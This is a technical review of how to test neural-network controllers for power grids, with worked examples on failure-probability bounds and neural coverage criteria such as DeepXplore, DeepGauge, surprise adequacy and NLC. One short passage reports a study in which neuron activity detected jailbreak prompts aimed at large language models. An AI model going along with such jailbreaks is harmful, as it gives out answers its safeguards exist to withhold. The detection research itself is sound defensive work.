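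The monotonicity assumption is doubtful for power grids. Extra demand in one place can relieve a line by drawing power in the opposite direction, and in the Spanish blackout, disconnecting customers tended to raise a voltage that was already too high. A learned controller makes the assumption even harder to defend. It might disconnect a large factory at 105% of normal demand and keep the grid safe, but do nothing at 103% and let a line overload. If a test at 105% showed the grid was safe, 103% would then be wrongly counted as safe too, and the upper bound on the failure probability could be too low.

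### A wrong distribution or a wrong simulator

All these methods estimate the probability of failure for the distribution and simulator the developer supplies. A small mistake in the distribution can make the estimate for a rare event very inaccurate. If the real standard deviation of the forecast error is 10% larger than assumed, the probability of exceeding the limits of ±4.75 is almost eight times as high. The shape of the distribution that far out is hard to determine from records, because under the assumed normal distribution an hourly error of that size would occur about once in 56 years.

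Wrong assumptions about dependence can be worse. Suppose two lines are each out of service in one hour in 1,000. If their outages are independent, both are out in one hour in a million. But if storms often bring down both, the second line might be out in 10% of the hours when the first is. Both would then be out in one hour in 10,000, which is 100 times as often.

With importance sampling, the developer can replace the assumed distribution p(x) in the weights with another plausible distribution and recalculate the estimate from the same runs. This works only if the proposal distribution samples enough of the failures that are likely under the new distribution. Comparing the estimates shows how much they depend on the assumed distribution, but not which distribution is right.

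The controller may also change the distribution by changing how people and equipment behave. *Performative Scenario Optimization* (2026) studies decisions that affect the conditions in which they are applied. Its basic guarantee holds for the distribution that one fixed decision produces. If a utility's new controller changes electricity prices and large customers shift their demand in response, samples collected before the change no longer represent operating conditions.

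Simulator errors are just as hard to rule out. If the simulator leaves out plants that disconnect when voltage is high, more runs will only give a more precise estimate for a grid without such plants. A developer can compare simulated outcomes with measurements, but the 3/n bound applies to those comparisons too. To show with 95% confidence that the simulator wrongly reports a safe outcome in fewer than one hour in a million, the developer would need three million independent hours of measurements without such an error. That is about 340 years of operation.

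## What do neural coverage criteria measure?

The estimates above depend only on whether the controller fails. A neural coverage criterion instead computes a score from the outputs of the network's neurons as it processes the tests. Most research on these criteria uses image classifiers.

### The analogy with code coverage

Software developers often measure statement coverage, the share of a program's lines that at least one test has run. It is of little use for testing a neural network, because the network's code does the same multiplications and additions for almost every input. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) ran ten random inputs through each of 15 networks, which was enough to run 100% of the code each time.

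DeepXplore proposed counting neurons instead of lines of code. Neuron coverage is the fraction of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a threshold t for at least one test. The idea is that different neurons respond to different features of the input. In a network that reads handwritten digits, about 84 of 268 neurons were active for a typical image. Two images of the same digit shared 74 active neurons on average, compared with 46 for two images of different digits.

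Pei and colleagues also used neuron coverage to generate tests. Their method needs several networks trained for the same task and an input that they all assign to the same class, c. It then works as follows:

1. Pick one network at random, along with a neuron that no test has activated yet.
2. Add up the other networks' confidence in class c, subtract λ₁ times the chosen network's confidence in c, and add λ₂ times the inactive neuron's output.
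3. Change the input slightly in the direction that raises this total fastest, within limits that keep it realistic, such as only making the whole image lighter or darker.
4. Repeat until the chosen network disagrees with the others.

In one case, a driving network steered left for a road image but steered right, into the guardrail, for a slightly darker version of it. Comparing the outputs of several networks avoids the need to label each new image by hand, but it misses any mistake that all the networks share. The developer of a grid controller could instead compare the controller's proposals with an optimal power flow (OPF) solution.

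It isn't clear how much the neuron term contributes. In three trials with digits, including the term raised neuron coverage by just over one percentage point and reduced the number of disagreements by 10% to 14%. Measured diversity rose by 7% to 30%, but the measure was how far each generated image had moved from its starting image, so the increase may only reflect larger changes to the images.

### Six neurons at two thresholds

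Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, use a small example network with two inputs and two hidden layers, each with three ReLU neurons. These are the outputs of its six hidden neurons for three inputs:

| Input | A1 | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| (0.1, −0.1) | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 8 |

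With a threshold of 0, the first two inputs activate every neuron except A3, so neuron coverage is 5/6, or 83%. With a threshold of 0.75, they activate only B1 and B2, so coverage is 2/6, or 33%. Adding the third input raises coverage to 100% at the lower threshold and 83% at the higher one.

The score also depends on the size of the inputs. This network has no constant terms, so multiplying an input by ten multiplies every neuron's output by ten. The first two inputs would then score 83% at a threshold of 0.75, although the same neurons are on as before. When output ranges differ between layers, Pei and colleagues rescale each layer's outputs to between 0 and 1 to make the layers comparable.

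A score of 100% can still leave most of the network's behaviour untested. Each combination of on and off neurons in a ReLU network corresponds to one of the straight pieces described earlier. Six neurons have up to 64 combinations, but these three inputs reach 100% at a threshold of 0 while testing only three combinations.

### How few inputs reach 100%

Sun and colleagues consider neuron coverage too weak because a few training inputs can be enough to reach 100%. Sekhon and Fleming (2019), in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, attribute to the same group an experiment in which 25 random inputs came close to 100%. Sekhon and Fleming used two inputs to reach 100% coverage of a small digit-recognition network, then found many more inputs on which similar networks disagreed. Coverage can't guide further testing once it reaches 100%, because it can't rise.

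Coverage doesn't always saturate this quickly. Sekhon and Fleming found that ten random inputs covered an average of 30.5% of neurons across three digit-recognition networks, even with a threshold of 0. With a threshold of 0.75, Pei and colleagues covered between 58% and 84% using all 10,000 test digits. Their method reached 100% on the same networks in under eight seconds, but only after they excluded the fully connected layers, where some neurons were very hard to activate. A reviewer therefore needs to know the threshold and which layers the developer counted.

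### Finer counts of each neuron's output

In *DeepGauge* (2018), Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues proposed several finer measures. The first three below use each neuron's lowest and highest output on the training data. N is the number of neurons.

- For k-multisection coverage, the developer divides each neuron's training range into k equal sections. The score is the number of sections that the tests reach, divided by k × N.
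- For boundary coverage, each neuron has two targets, an output below its training range and an output above it. The score is the number of targets reached, divided by 2N.
- Strong-activation coverage uses only the upper target, so the score is the number of neurons that exceed their training maximum, divided by N.
- For top-k coverage, a neuron counts if its output is among the k largest in its layer for at least one test. The score is the number of such neurons divided by N.

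Suppose a neuron's outputs ranged from 0 to 10 in training, and this range is split into k = 5 equal sections. Test outputs of 1, 1.5 and 9 fall in two of the five sections. An output of 12 falls in none of them, but counts towards boundary and strong-activation coverage.

A low boundary score can be a good sign, because tests that closely resemble the training data rarely push neurons outside their training ranges. Full boundary coverage may also be impossible. If a ReLU neuron output zero for at least one training input, its training minimum is zero, and no test can produce a lower output.

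Counting combinations of neurons leads to the opposite problem from quick saturation, because nearly every input counts as new. One variant of top-k coverage counts the distinct sets of neurons with the largest outputs. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, tested this variant with k = 10 on an image network. Each of the 10,000 test images produced a new set, and so did each of 100,000 noisy copies of just 100 images. Similarly, nearly every load pattern in OPF-Learn had a new active set.

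### Criteria from avionics software

Aviation guidance requires a stricter test of the most critical conventional software, called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). Tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Suppose a program disconnects customers if frequency or voltage is low, unless an operator has blocked it. Four tests are enough:

| Test | Frequency low | Voltage low | Operator has blocked it | Customers disconnected |
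|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 3 | No | No | No | No |
| 4 | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Changing only the frequency changes the outcome (tests 2 and 3), as does changing only the voltage (tests 3 and 4) or only the operator's block (tests 1 and 4).

Sun and colleagues treat each neuron as a decision and the neurons in the previous layer as its conditions. In their sign-sign coverage, two inputs cover a pair of neurons if going from one input to the other switches the earlier neuron on or off, switches no other neuron in that layer, and also switches the later neuron. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) explains that the aim is to test how simple features affect more complex ones, as well as whether each feature appears. Three related criteria replace one or both switches with a change in value, and the developer decides how large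 that change must be.

Sun and colleagues' criterion doesn't isolate a cause as reliably as MC/DC does. In the example network, B1's value before the ReLU is 2 × A1 − 7 × A2 + A3. Sun and colleagues say that the inputs (0.1, 0) and (0, −1) cover the pair A1 and B1. Between these inputs, A1 falls from 0.4 to 0, A2 rises from 0 to 2, and B1 falls from 0.8 to −14 before the ReLU. They count A2 as unchanged because its value was not negative for either input, but the −14 comes entirely from A2. If only A1 had changed, B1 would have been 0, which still counts as on by their definition.

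The number of targets also grows quickly when a criterion covers pairs of neurons. A network with four hidden layers of 512 neurons has 2,048 hidden neurons but 786,432 pairs of neurons in adjacent hidden layers. For large networks, *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) applies the criteria to groups of neurons instead. Yuan and colleagues left sign-sign coverage out of their comparison because it was infeasible to compute for modern networks.

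### Distance from the training data

Surprise adequacy, which Kim, Feldt and Yoo introduced in 2019, comes closest to a statement about training data. It measures how far the neuron outputs for a new input are from those for the training inputs. There are three main versions:

- The likelihood version uses kernel density estimation, described earlier, to measure how rare the outputs are.
- The distance version is for classifiers. It divides the distance to the nearest training input of the same predicted class by the distance from that training input to the nearest one of another class. If these distances are 3 and 6, the surprise is 0.5.
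- The Mahalanobis version measures the distance from the average training output, allowing for how much the neurons normally vary and how they vary together.

To compute surprise coverage from these values, the developer chooses an upper limit, divides the range from zero to that limit into equal buckets, and reports the share of buckets that contain at least one test. With a limit of 2 and ten buckets, tests with surprise values of 0.05, 0.15, 0.5 and 1.3 fall into three buckets, so the coverage is 30%.

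A high score means that the tests range from familiar to unfamiliar inputs, not that the training data cover the operating region. The individual surprise values are more useful for checking whether the data cover that region. A developer could compute them for a year of operating records and investigate the hours furthest from the training data.

A coverage criterion that uses only a network's neurons cannot detect conditions that are missing from the network's inputs. For example, if the network receives only demand, the criterion would miss line outages.

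### Paths through the network

*NPC* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) aims to connect its score more clearly to the network's decisions. For each input, it works backwards from the network's output for the predicted class to calculate how much each neuron contributed. In each layer, it keeps the largest contributors until they account for a chosen share of the output, such as 80%. These neurons form the input's critical path.

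The researchers group similar paths from the training data and merge each group into a typical path. In each layer, they compare a test's path with a typical path by dividing the number of neurons that appear in both paths by the number that appear in either. If the test's path contains neurons 1, 2 and 5, and the typical path contains 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8, the similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. They split the range of similarities into 200 buckets, and the score is the share of buckets that the tests fill across all classes, groups and layers. A second version compares the sizes of the neurons' outputs along the path.

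The paths seem to matter to the network's decisions. In one image network, they contained an average of 13.3% of the neurons in each layer. Switching those neurons off changed every prediction, while switching off all the others changed only 1.5% of predictions. But the method requires classes, so it suits a network that labels grid states as secure or insecure better than one that proposes generator settings.

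### Neural Coverage

Yuan and colleagues argue that all these criteria lose information when they divide continuous outputs into categories such as on and off. They presented an alternative, Neural Coverage (NLC), at the 2023 International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE). They designed it to meet eight requirements:

1. Describe each neuron's continuous output precisely.
2. Include the correlations between neurons.
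3. Analyse how the outputs of a whole layer are distributed.
4. Take into account which outputs are common and which are rare.
5. Allow the use of information from the training data.
6. Use matrix calculations, which run fast on graphics processors.
7. Update cheaply as new tests arrive.
8. Need no settings such as thresholds.

NLC is based on variance, which measures how widely one neuron's output varies, and covariance, which measures how two neurons vary together. For a layer with m neurons, the score is

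NLC = (1/m²) × the sum of |cov(i, j)| over all i and j,

where cov(i, i) is the variance of neuron i. The network's score is the sum over its layers. If two neurons have variances of 4 and 9 and a covariance of −3, their layer scores (4 + 9 + 3 + 3)/4 = 4.75.

The researchers first tested whether NLC reflects the diversity of a test suite. They compared the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with noisy copies of 100 of those images. They assumed that the original set was the most diverse, followed by the larger set of copies. This table shows how much each set added to the score of the training data on one network:

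| Test images | NLC | k-multisection coverage, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 originals | 1.03 | 8.52% |
| 100,000 noisy copies of 100 images | 0.47 | 28.37% |
| 10,000 noisy copies of 100 images | 0.05 | 26.96% |

NLC gave the expected order, while most of the older criteria gave the highest score to the largest set.

They then used adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a network err. On the same network, the NLC increase was 1.0 for ordinary test images and 2.4 and 22.9 for two sets of adversarial examples. Basic neuron coverage was lower for both adversarial sets than for the ordinary images.

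The final experiment used the criteria to guide a program that altered images at random and kept a change if the score rose. With NLC, the network misclassified 8,716 of the 10,000 images the program produced, compared with 4,730 of 10,000 for purely random changes. This comparison isn't quite fair, because only the guided changes had to stay within limits on how far an image could change. Under the same limits, the top-k combination count led to 5,983 errors in 9,380 images.

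### A score that can fall as tests are added

*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova et al., ICSE 2026) argues that NLC is not a coverage criterion. Adding tests should never lower a coverage score, because a new test cannot undo what earlier tests covered. If two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 in a neuron, the variance is 100. Adding tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, although the larger suite covers at least as much.

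Yuan and colleagues had noticed this problem, so they ignore any test that would lower the score. But the score then depends on the order of the tests. If ±10 comes first, the score is 100 and ±5 has no effect. If ±5 comes first, the score is 25, and adding ±10 raises it only to 62.5. Kim and colleagues shuffled the same test images 20 times for each of six combinations of network and data set. The gap between the highest and lowest scores was 0.84% to 4.22% of the highest score for CIFAR-10, and 7.46% to 10.42% for ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs.

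The fix can also discard new behaviour. If the outputs so far are 10 and −10, a test with an output of 12 lies outside their range, but the method would ignore it because it would lower the variance from 100 to 98.7.

NLC has no upper limit either, so a developer can't tell what share of the targets the tests have reached or when to stop. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge the lack of a limit, but argue that neural coverage isn't directly comparable to software coverage and advise developers to raise the score as far as they can. They also suggest that once the variance stops rising, the tests have nearly explored the neuron's behaviour. In the example, however, the score would stay at 100 whether or not the developer ran a thousand tests with outputs between −10 and +10.

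### What the total leaves out

Adding up the covariances also hides how the neurons vary together. Kim and colleagues give an example with three neurons that each have a variance of 4. In one case, the first and second neurons have a covariance of 1, as do the second and third. In the other, only the first and third vary together, with a covariance of 2. Both cases score 16/9, or about 1.78.

The formula can give less varied behaviour a higher score. Two neurons that each have a variance of 1 score 0.5 if they are uncorrelated but 1 if they are perfectly correlated, even though their outputs then lie on a single line.

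Kim and colleagues suggest using the determinant of the covariance matrix, which reflects the volume that the outputs fill. The determinant is 56 and 48 in their two cases, and it would be 1 for the unrelated neurons and 0 for the pair that moves together. They accept that this would not solve NLC's more basic problems. It would also add a new problem, because a single neuron with a constant output makes the determinant for its layer zero.

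Another problem is that layers contribute very unequally to NLC. If one layer's outputs are ten times as large as another's, its variances are 100 times as large. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the last layer supplied over 89% of the total in every case. If the same happened in a network that proposes generator settings, NLC would mostly measure how widely those settings vary, which a developer can measure directly. The researchers recommend reporting a separate score for each layer.

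### Coverage and fault detection

Kim and colleagues also question the rankings behind NLC's good results. Noisy copies of 100 images may look repetitive to a person but still produce varied neuron outputs. The researchers compared how often each output value occurred, using a divergence that is zero for identical distributions. Copies of 100 randomly chosen images differed from the full test set by 0.00006 on average, while copies of 100 similar images differed by 0.011. The divergence is a coarse measure of diversity, but the results show that the ranking depends on how diversity is defined.

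They argue more broadly that coverage and fault detection are different properties. A single test that exposes a fault usually covers less of a program than a large suite of ordinary tests that finds none. Likewise, a set of adversarial examples may cause many errors but leave most ordinary conditions untested, so there is no reason to require it to have higher coverage.

Kim and colleagues directly tested one of the rankings that Yuan and colleagues had assumed. Yuan's group had altered 1,000 images with techniques that produce adversarial examples, but without changing the network's answers. They assumed that these images should score lower than the 10,000 originals, which included some that the network got wrong. Kim's group created 101 mutants, which are versions of a network with deliberate faults like those developers introduce by mistake. They then counted how many mutants each set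 of images exposed. The original images exposed 44 and the altered ones exposed 46.

The difference of two mutants is too small to show that the altered images are better tests, and Kim and colleagues do not say how many altered images they used. If there were as many as in the original set, the result would not address the argument about numbers. The result does show that altered images can expose faults even if the original network still classifies them as before, probably because the changes move them closer to the boundary between classes, where a slightly different network may classify them differently. The critique does not reject all the evidence for NLC, since Kim and colleagues consider the experiment on guiding image changes properly designed.

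## Does higher neural coverage find more failures?

A developer who reports a high neural coverage score usually wants a reviewer to conclude that the tests would have exposed most of the network's failures. That conclusion can rest on any of three claims:

- Of two test suites of the same size, the one with the higher score contains more failures.
- A program that changes inputs to raise the score finds more failures than one that ignores the score.
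- Once the score reaches a certain level, few failures remain, so the tester can stop.

Each claim needs its own evidence, because a score might guide a search well without indicating when to end it. Researchers have mostly tested the first two claims, nearly always on image classifiers.

### Larger suites score higher anyway

Differences in test suite size can make neuron coverage seem to predict failures when it doesn't. Suppose a network misclassifies 10% of images. Suites of 100 images then contain about 10 errors each, and suites of 1,000 contain about 100. The larger suites also activate more neurons, say 75% instead of 60%. Across all the suites together, coverage and errors will be strongly correlated, even if they are uncorrelated among suites of the same size.

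In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2014), Inozemtseva and Holmes report this effect in ordinary software. They built 31,000 test suites for five large Java programs and counted how many planted faults each suite exposed. Among suites with the same number of tests, the correlation between code coverage and faults found was low to moderate. They concluded that low coverage can reveal code that needs more tests, but that high coverage is a poor goal. Code coverage was therefore a weaker precedent for neural coverage than it seemed, even when neural coverage was first proposed.

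### Random suites of ordinary images

Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues tested the first claim without this problem in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* (2021). They used six combinations of a network and a set of images, such as handwritten digits or house numbers. For each combination, they drew 60 random suites of 100 images, 60 of 200, and so on up to 1,000, and calculated correlations only among suites of the same size. None of the images had been altered to cause errors.

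They also avoided counting the same fault many times, because a developer learns more from five images misclassified for five different reasons than from twelve misclassified images that all show a 4 with a closed top. The researchers described each misclassified image by 512 features from a separate image network, added its true class and the wrong answer, and used a clustering algorithm to group similar images. Each group counted as one fault. The six combinations each had between 85 and 187 faults.

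Two of the networks were retrained on 85% of the images in one group at a time to test whether the groups reflected shared causes. The retrained networks correctly classified an average of 67% and 69% of the group's remaining images, compared with 28% and 30% of the images in other groups. The groups are imperfect, but counting them gives a better estimate of the number of faults than counting wrong answers.

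Each measure had 30 chances to show a correlation with the number of faults, from six combinations and five suite sizes:

| Measure | Significant positive correlations, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| k-multisection coverage | 5 |
| Top-k coverage | 4 |
| Surprise coverage, likelihood version | 3 |
| Neuron coverage | 2 |
| Boundary coverage | 2 |
| Strong-activation coverage | 2 |
| Surprise coverage, distance version | 0 |
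| Standard deviation of image features | 10 |
| Geometric diversity of image features | 30 |

The seven neural criteria together had 18 significant positive correlations out of 210. Chance alone would produce about five, so there may be a real relationship, but it must be small. With only 60 suites, a correlation has to reach about 0.25 to be significant, and a true correlation of 0.2 would lead to a significant result only about a third of the time. If all 210 true correlations were equal, they would have to be around 0.08 to produce about 18 significant positive results. A developer who picked two suites at random and guessed that the one with higher coverage contained more faults would then be right about 53% of the time.

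Two features of the experiment limit how widely its results apply. First, the networks were unusually inaccurate. LeNet-5, a standard digit-recognition network, classified only 87.85% of the test images correctly, while the same design reached 98.93% in another study discussed below. Second, random suites of the same size tend to have similar coverage, so the experiment provides little evidence about suites deliberately built to have much higher coverage.

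### Diversity of the inputs

Geometric diversity, the last measure in the table, does not use the network under test. A separate image network turns each image into a list of features, and the score is the squared volume of the shape spanned by these lists. Two images with features (1, 0) and (0, 1) score 1. If the second image instead has features (0.8, 0.6), which are closer to the first image's, the score falls to 0.36. Two identical images score 0.

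All 30 correlations between geometric diversity and faults were positive and significant, but modest. In four of the six combinations, they ranged from 0.25 to 0.39. At those values, the more diverse of two random suites would find more faults about 58% to 63% of the time. That is better than with neural coverage, but far from a guarantee that a diverse suite finds most faults.

Part of this success may come from how Aghababaeyan and colleagues counted faults. They used features from the same image network to measure diversity and to group the errors, so a suite that is spread out in those features could reach more groups almost automatically. They checked for this by grouping all the test images, whether classified correctly or not, and testing whether suites that reached more of these groups also contained more faults. They found no significant positive correlation in eight tests. That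 is reassuring, but the tests covered only two of the six combinations, and a fault count that didn't use those features would be more convincing. In preliminary work, they found no significant correlation between the plain number of errors and either diversity or coverage.

A grid developer could not use the formula unchanged, because the volume is zero whenever a suite has more samples than features. If the features are the 99 loads of the 118-bus grid, every suite of 100 or more load patterns scores zero.

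Input distribution coverage, which Dola and colleagues proposed in 2023, also measures the inputs. It uses a generative model to compress each input into a few variables, divides each variable into bins, and counts combinations of bins, much like the combinatorial coverage described earlier. Dola and colleagues report that this coverage correlates strongly with faults.

This result supports measuring coverage over the generative model's variables, but not inside the network under test. For controllers, a weakness of this method is that the generative model learns its variables from existing data, so a condition absent from those data may have no bin of its own. If every example has all lines in service, a developer could reach 100% coverage without simulating an outage.

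### Was it the coverage or the attack?

Much of the early evidence for neural coverage came from adversarial examples. DeepGauge, for instance, found that adding them to a test suite tended to raise most of the paper's coverage scores, which seemed to link high coverage with failures.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) offered another explanation in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*. The programs that produced these inputs were searching for errors, so they could be expected to find some, and the rise in coverage may have been a side effect. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers found adversarial examples throughout the small regions into which the criteria divide a network's behaviour, while natural images were very sparse there. If failures are everywhere, a search can find them without reaching new regions, so higher coverage does not explain its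 success.

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested the second claim by adding a coverage term to two standard attacks, CW and PGD, which change an image slightly to cause an error. The term rewards the attack for spreading activity evenly over the neurons in a layer, which switches on neurons that would otherwise stay off. By changing the term's weight and other settings, they produced 2,095 suites of 100 images each for eight networks (six classifiers and two that steer a car).

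With the coverage term switched off, the attacks succeeded on 65% of images on average. At a weight of 1 they succeeded on 53%, and at a weight of 100,000 on 35%. The researchers then correlated neuron coverage with the success rate for each network and attack, at four thresholds for counting a neuron as active. That makes 64 results. Only two were strongly positive, meaning at least 0.7, while 33 were negative. These are the correlations at a threshold of 0.2:

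| Network | Task | CW attack | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCNet5 | Digits | −0.23 | −0.52 |
| FCNet10 | Digits | 0.76 | −0.16 |
| Conv1DNet | Digits | none | −0.37 |
| Conv2DNet | Digits | −0.20 | −0.04 |
| ResNet56 | Small photographs | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| DenseNet121 | Small photographs | −0.21 | 0.18 |
| DAVE2 | Steering | −0.17 | −0.16 |
| DAVE2-N | Steering | none | −0.10 |

Both strong results came from FCNet10 under the CW attack, at thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5. With a threshold of 0, the same suites gave a correlation of −0.67. No threshold is obviously correct, so a developer could report that higher coverage predicts more failures or that it predicts fewer, depending on the threshold chosen.

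These correlations are better described as inconsistent than weak. For ResNet56, five of the eight were between 0.52 and 0.59, a fairly clear positive relationship that the count of "strong" results leaves out. Only one of the 33 negative correlations was strong. It was −0.83, for DenseNet121 at a threshold of 0, where the original images already activated 96.46% of neurons and the attacks raised that figure by at most 0.06%, so coverage varied too little for the correlation to mean much.

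The design also favours a negative result to some extent, because giving an attack a second goal, even an unrelated one such as making images greener, will usually make it worse at the first. The experiment shows that adding coverage as a goal makes an already effective attack succeed less often, but it doesn't show how coverage compares with no guidance at all.

Finding fewer failures might be acceptable if they were more varied. Harel-Canada and colleagues did not group failures by cause, but they measured how evenly the network's answers were spread over the possible classes. Higher coverage was strongly associated with a more even spread in 3 of 64 results and negatively correlated with it in 21. Higher coverage also tended to make images less natural, with negative correlations in 44 of 64 results. For a grid controller, the equivalent would be load patterns that could never occur.

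### Random changes against gradients

In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) compared two complete search methods, DeepHunter and the PGD attack, and PGD found more failures. DeepHunter randomly alters images, for example by rotating, blurring or brightening them, and uses coverage to guide its search. PGD calculates the gradient, which gives how each pixel should change to increase the network's error.

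Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, adding satellite images, a larger network and a gradient attack that takes less compute. They again found significantly higher error rates with the gradient attacks (p < 0.001). They also restricted DeepHunter either to changes such as brightness and noise or to changes such as rotation and blurring. The two versions did not differ significantly, so the rotations and blurring don't seem to explain DeepHunter's lower error rates.

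The replication makes the ranking more reliable, but it doesn't isolate the effect of coverage. A gradient attack computes which direction leads to an error, while DeepHunter tries random changes and keeps some of them. Running DeepHunter with and without its coverage feedback would show what coverage contributes. Yuan and colleagues came closer to this comparison. They found that image changes guided by NLC caused more errors than random ones, although the two kinds of change didn't have the same limits. NLC may therefore be a useful search guide even though, according to the ICSE 2026 critique, it isn't really a coverage score.

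DeepHunter found errors that the gradient attacks missed. When Yang and colleagues retrained networks to resist gradient attacks, the networks became less accurate on DeepHunter's images (p = 0.024). Retraining on DeepHunter's images also didn't fix the errors that the gradient attacks found. This held even when DeepHunter was limited to the kinds of changes a gradient attack could also make, although changing the brightness of a whole image is still quite different from adjusting each pixel separately. A developer has good reason to use more than one kind of search, but the benefit may come from the different ways of changing the images rather than from coverage.

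Gradients may be harder to obtain for power grids. A developer who owns the controller's neural network can calculate its gradients, but a failure such as an overloaded line also depends on the power flow and any protection equipment in the simulation. If part of the simulation gives no gradient, the developer must choose between random changes, coverage and a score such as line loading. No experiment here compares coverage with line loading.

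### Does training on the new tests help?

A fourth claim is that inputs which raise coverage are especially valuable as training data. Yan and colleagues added increasing numbers of these inputs to the training data, and none of their measures of network quality improved steadily as coverage rose. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern, then tested the claim more directly by dividing altered images that a network misclassified into those that raised coverage and those that didn't. Retraining on the first group was not significantly better than retraining on the second on any of 11 measures of robustness (p-values ranged from 0.079 to 0.487). A large advantage would probably have shown up, but the result doesn't prove that the two groups are equally useful.

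Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) studied 100 networks in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*. They trained 25 on standard digit and photograph sets, then retrained each one three times, adding adversarial examples from a different attack each time. They compared the increase in coverage from the adversarial examples with the increase in robustness after retraining. They found no positive correlation for any coverage criterion, and a negative correlation for top-k coverage on the photographs. The researchers suggest that retraining may change a network so much that it is practically a new one, whereas fixing a bug leaves most of a program unchanged.

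Their best-known result compares networks with one another. They measured each network's neuron coverage on the standard test images and compared it with CLEVER, a robustness score that estimates how much an input must change before the network changes its answer. The correlation between coverage and this score was −0.16 to −0.29. Every network for a given image set received the same tests, so the differences in coverage came from the networks. The result therefore can't show whether a test suite with higher coverage finds more failures, although people sometimes cite it as evidence on that question.

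Dong and colleagues also found that the results varied with the type of network. In the GoogLeNet family, correlations were often in the opposite direction from those in other families, especially between measures of the attacks and improvements in robustness, so a result from one design may not apply to another.

### When to stop

None of these experiments tests the third claim directly. A direct test would raise coverage step by step, stop at a fixed level such as 90%, and count the known faults the tests had missed. The level would be useful only if the number of missed faults was consistently low across many networks.

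The figures that Harel-Canada and colleagues report make this look unlikely for neuron coverage. These are the shares of neurons that the original images activated before any attack:

| Network | Threshold 0 | Threshold 0.2 | Threshold 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCNet5 | 96.09% | 61.21% | 4.33% |
| ResNet56 | 95.07% | 26.87% | 1.29% |
| DenseNet121 | 96.46% | 12.88% | 0.16% |
| DAVE2 | 78.11% | 13.32% | 0.72% |

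If the coverage target is 90%, a developer using a threshold of 0 could stop testing the first three networks before looking for any failures. The target is practically unattainable at a threshold of 0.75. The largest increase for DenseNet121 was 31.87% of its original coverage, from 0.16% to about 0.21%.

The Good-Turing estimate would be a better basis for deciding when to stop testing if the developer applied it to kinds of failure. If 8 kinds of failure have each appeared exactly once in 10,000 independent runs from the operating distribution, the chance that the next run shows a new kind is about 0.08%.

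### More favourable results

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020) were more positive in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage: How Far Are We?* They found that criteria that count parts of the network and those that don't can complement each other, and they identified situations in which existing criteria are useful. This is compatible with the few significant correlations above, since a criterion can help in some settings without being reliable in general.

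Researchers have also begun to apply the criteria to large language models. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared ordinary prompts with jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into giving answers it should refuse. The two kinds of prompt activated clearly different neurons, and a detector based on this difference classified about 94% of prompts correctly.

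This shows that neuron activity can help recognise a known kind of attack, which is closer to monitoring than to measuring a test suite. Jailbreak prompts often have an unusual style or length, so they could activate different neurons whether or not they succeed. To show that higher coverage finds more failures, researchers would need to compare equally large sets of similar prompts and check whether the sets with higher coverage cause more kinds of failure.

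### How far the weak correlation is established

The main experiments differ in what they varied and in what they counted as a failure:

| Researchers | Networks | What they varied | What they measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aghababaeyan and colleagues | Small image classifiers | Random choice of ordinary images | Groups of similar errors |
| Harel-Canada and colleagues | Six image classifiers, two steering networks | Reward for coverage during an attack | Success rate of the attack |
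| Yang and colleagues | Image classifiers | Search method, retraining data | Errors on altered images, robustness |
| Dong and colleagues | Image classifiers | Network design, retraining data | Robustness |

There is fairly good evidence that the older criteria barely predict the number of faults when image classifiers are tested with random suites of ordinary images. It comes mainly from one group of researchers, but they used six combinations of network and images, controlled for suite size and tried to count distinct causes of failure. For adversarial examples, the correlation between coverage and failures can be positive or negative, depending on the network, the attack and the threshold, so a developer can't assume either. The evidence against using coverage to guide a search for failures is weaker, because the studies compared it with strong gradient attacks and not with an unguided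 search.

The evidence on controllers is very limited. The two steering networks share one design and one set of driving images, and the researchers tested only basic neuron coverage on them. They also had to turn steering angles into classes, so they divided the range into 25 intervals of 2 degrees and counted a change of interval as a failure. A change from 2.9 to 3.1 degrees could therefore count as a failure, even though a larger change from 1.1 to 2.9 degrees would not. None of the experiments tested a network that proposes generator settings.

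A grid developer could fill this gap with little computation. On the 118-bus grid, running a network and a power flow takes 11 milliseconds per case, or about 18 minutes for 100,000 cases. The developer would divide the cases at random into 200 suites of 500 and count the distinct faults in each, treating all overloads of the same line after the same outage as one fault. With 200 suites, the developer would have about an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.2 between coverage and fault count. Because random suites may all have similar coverage, the developer should also build some suites of 500 with deliberately high or low coverage.

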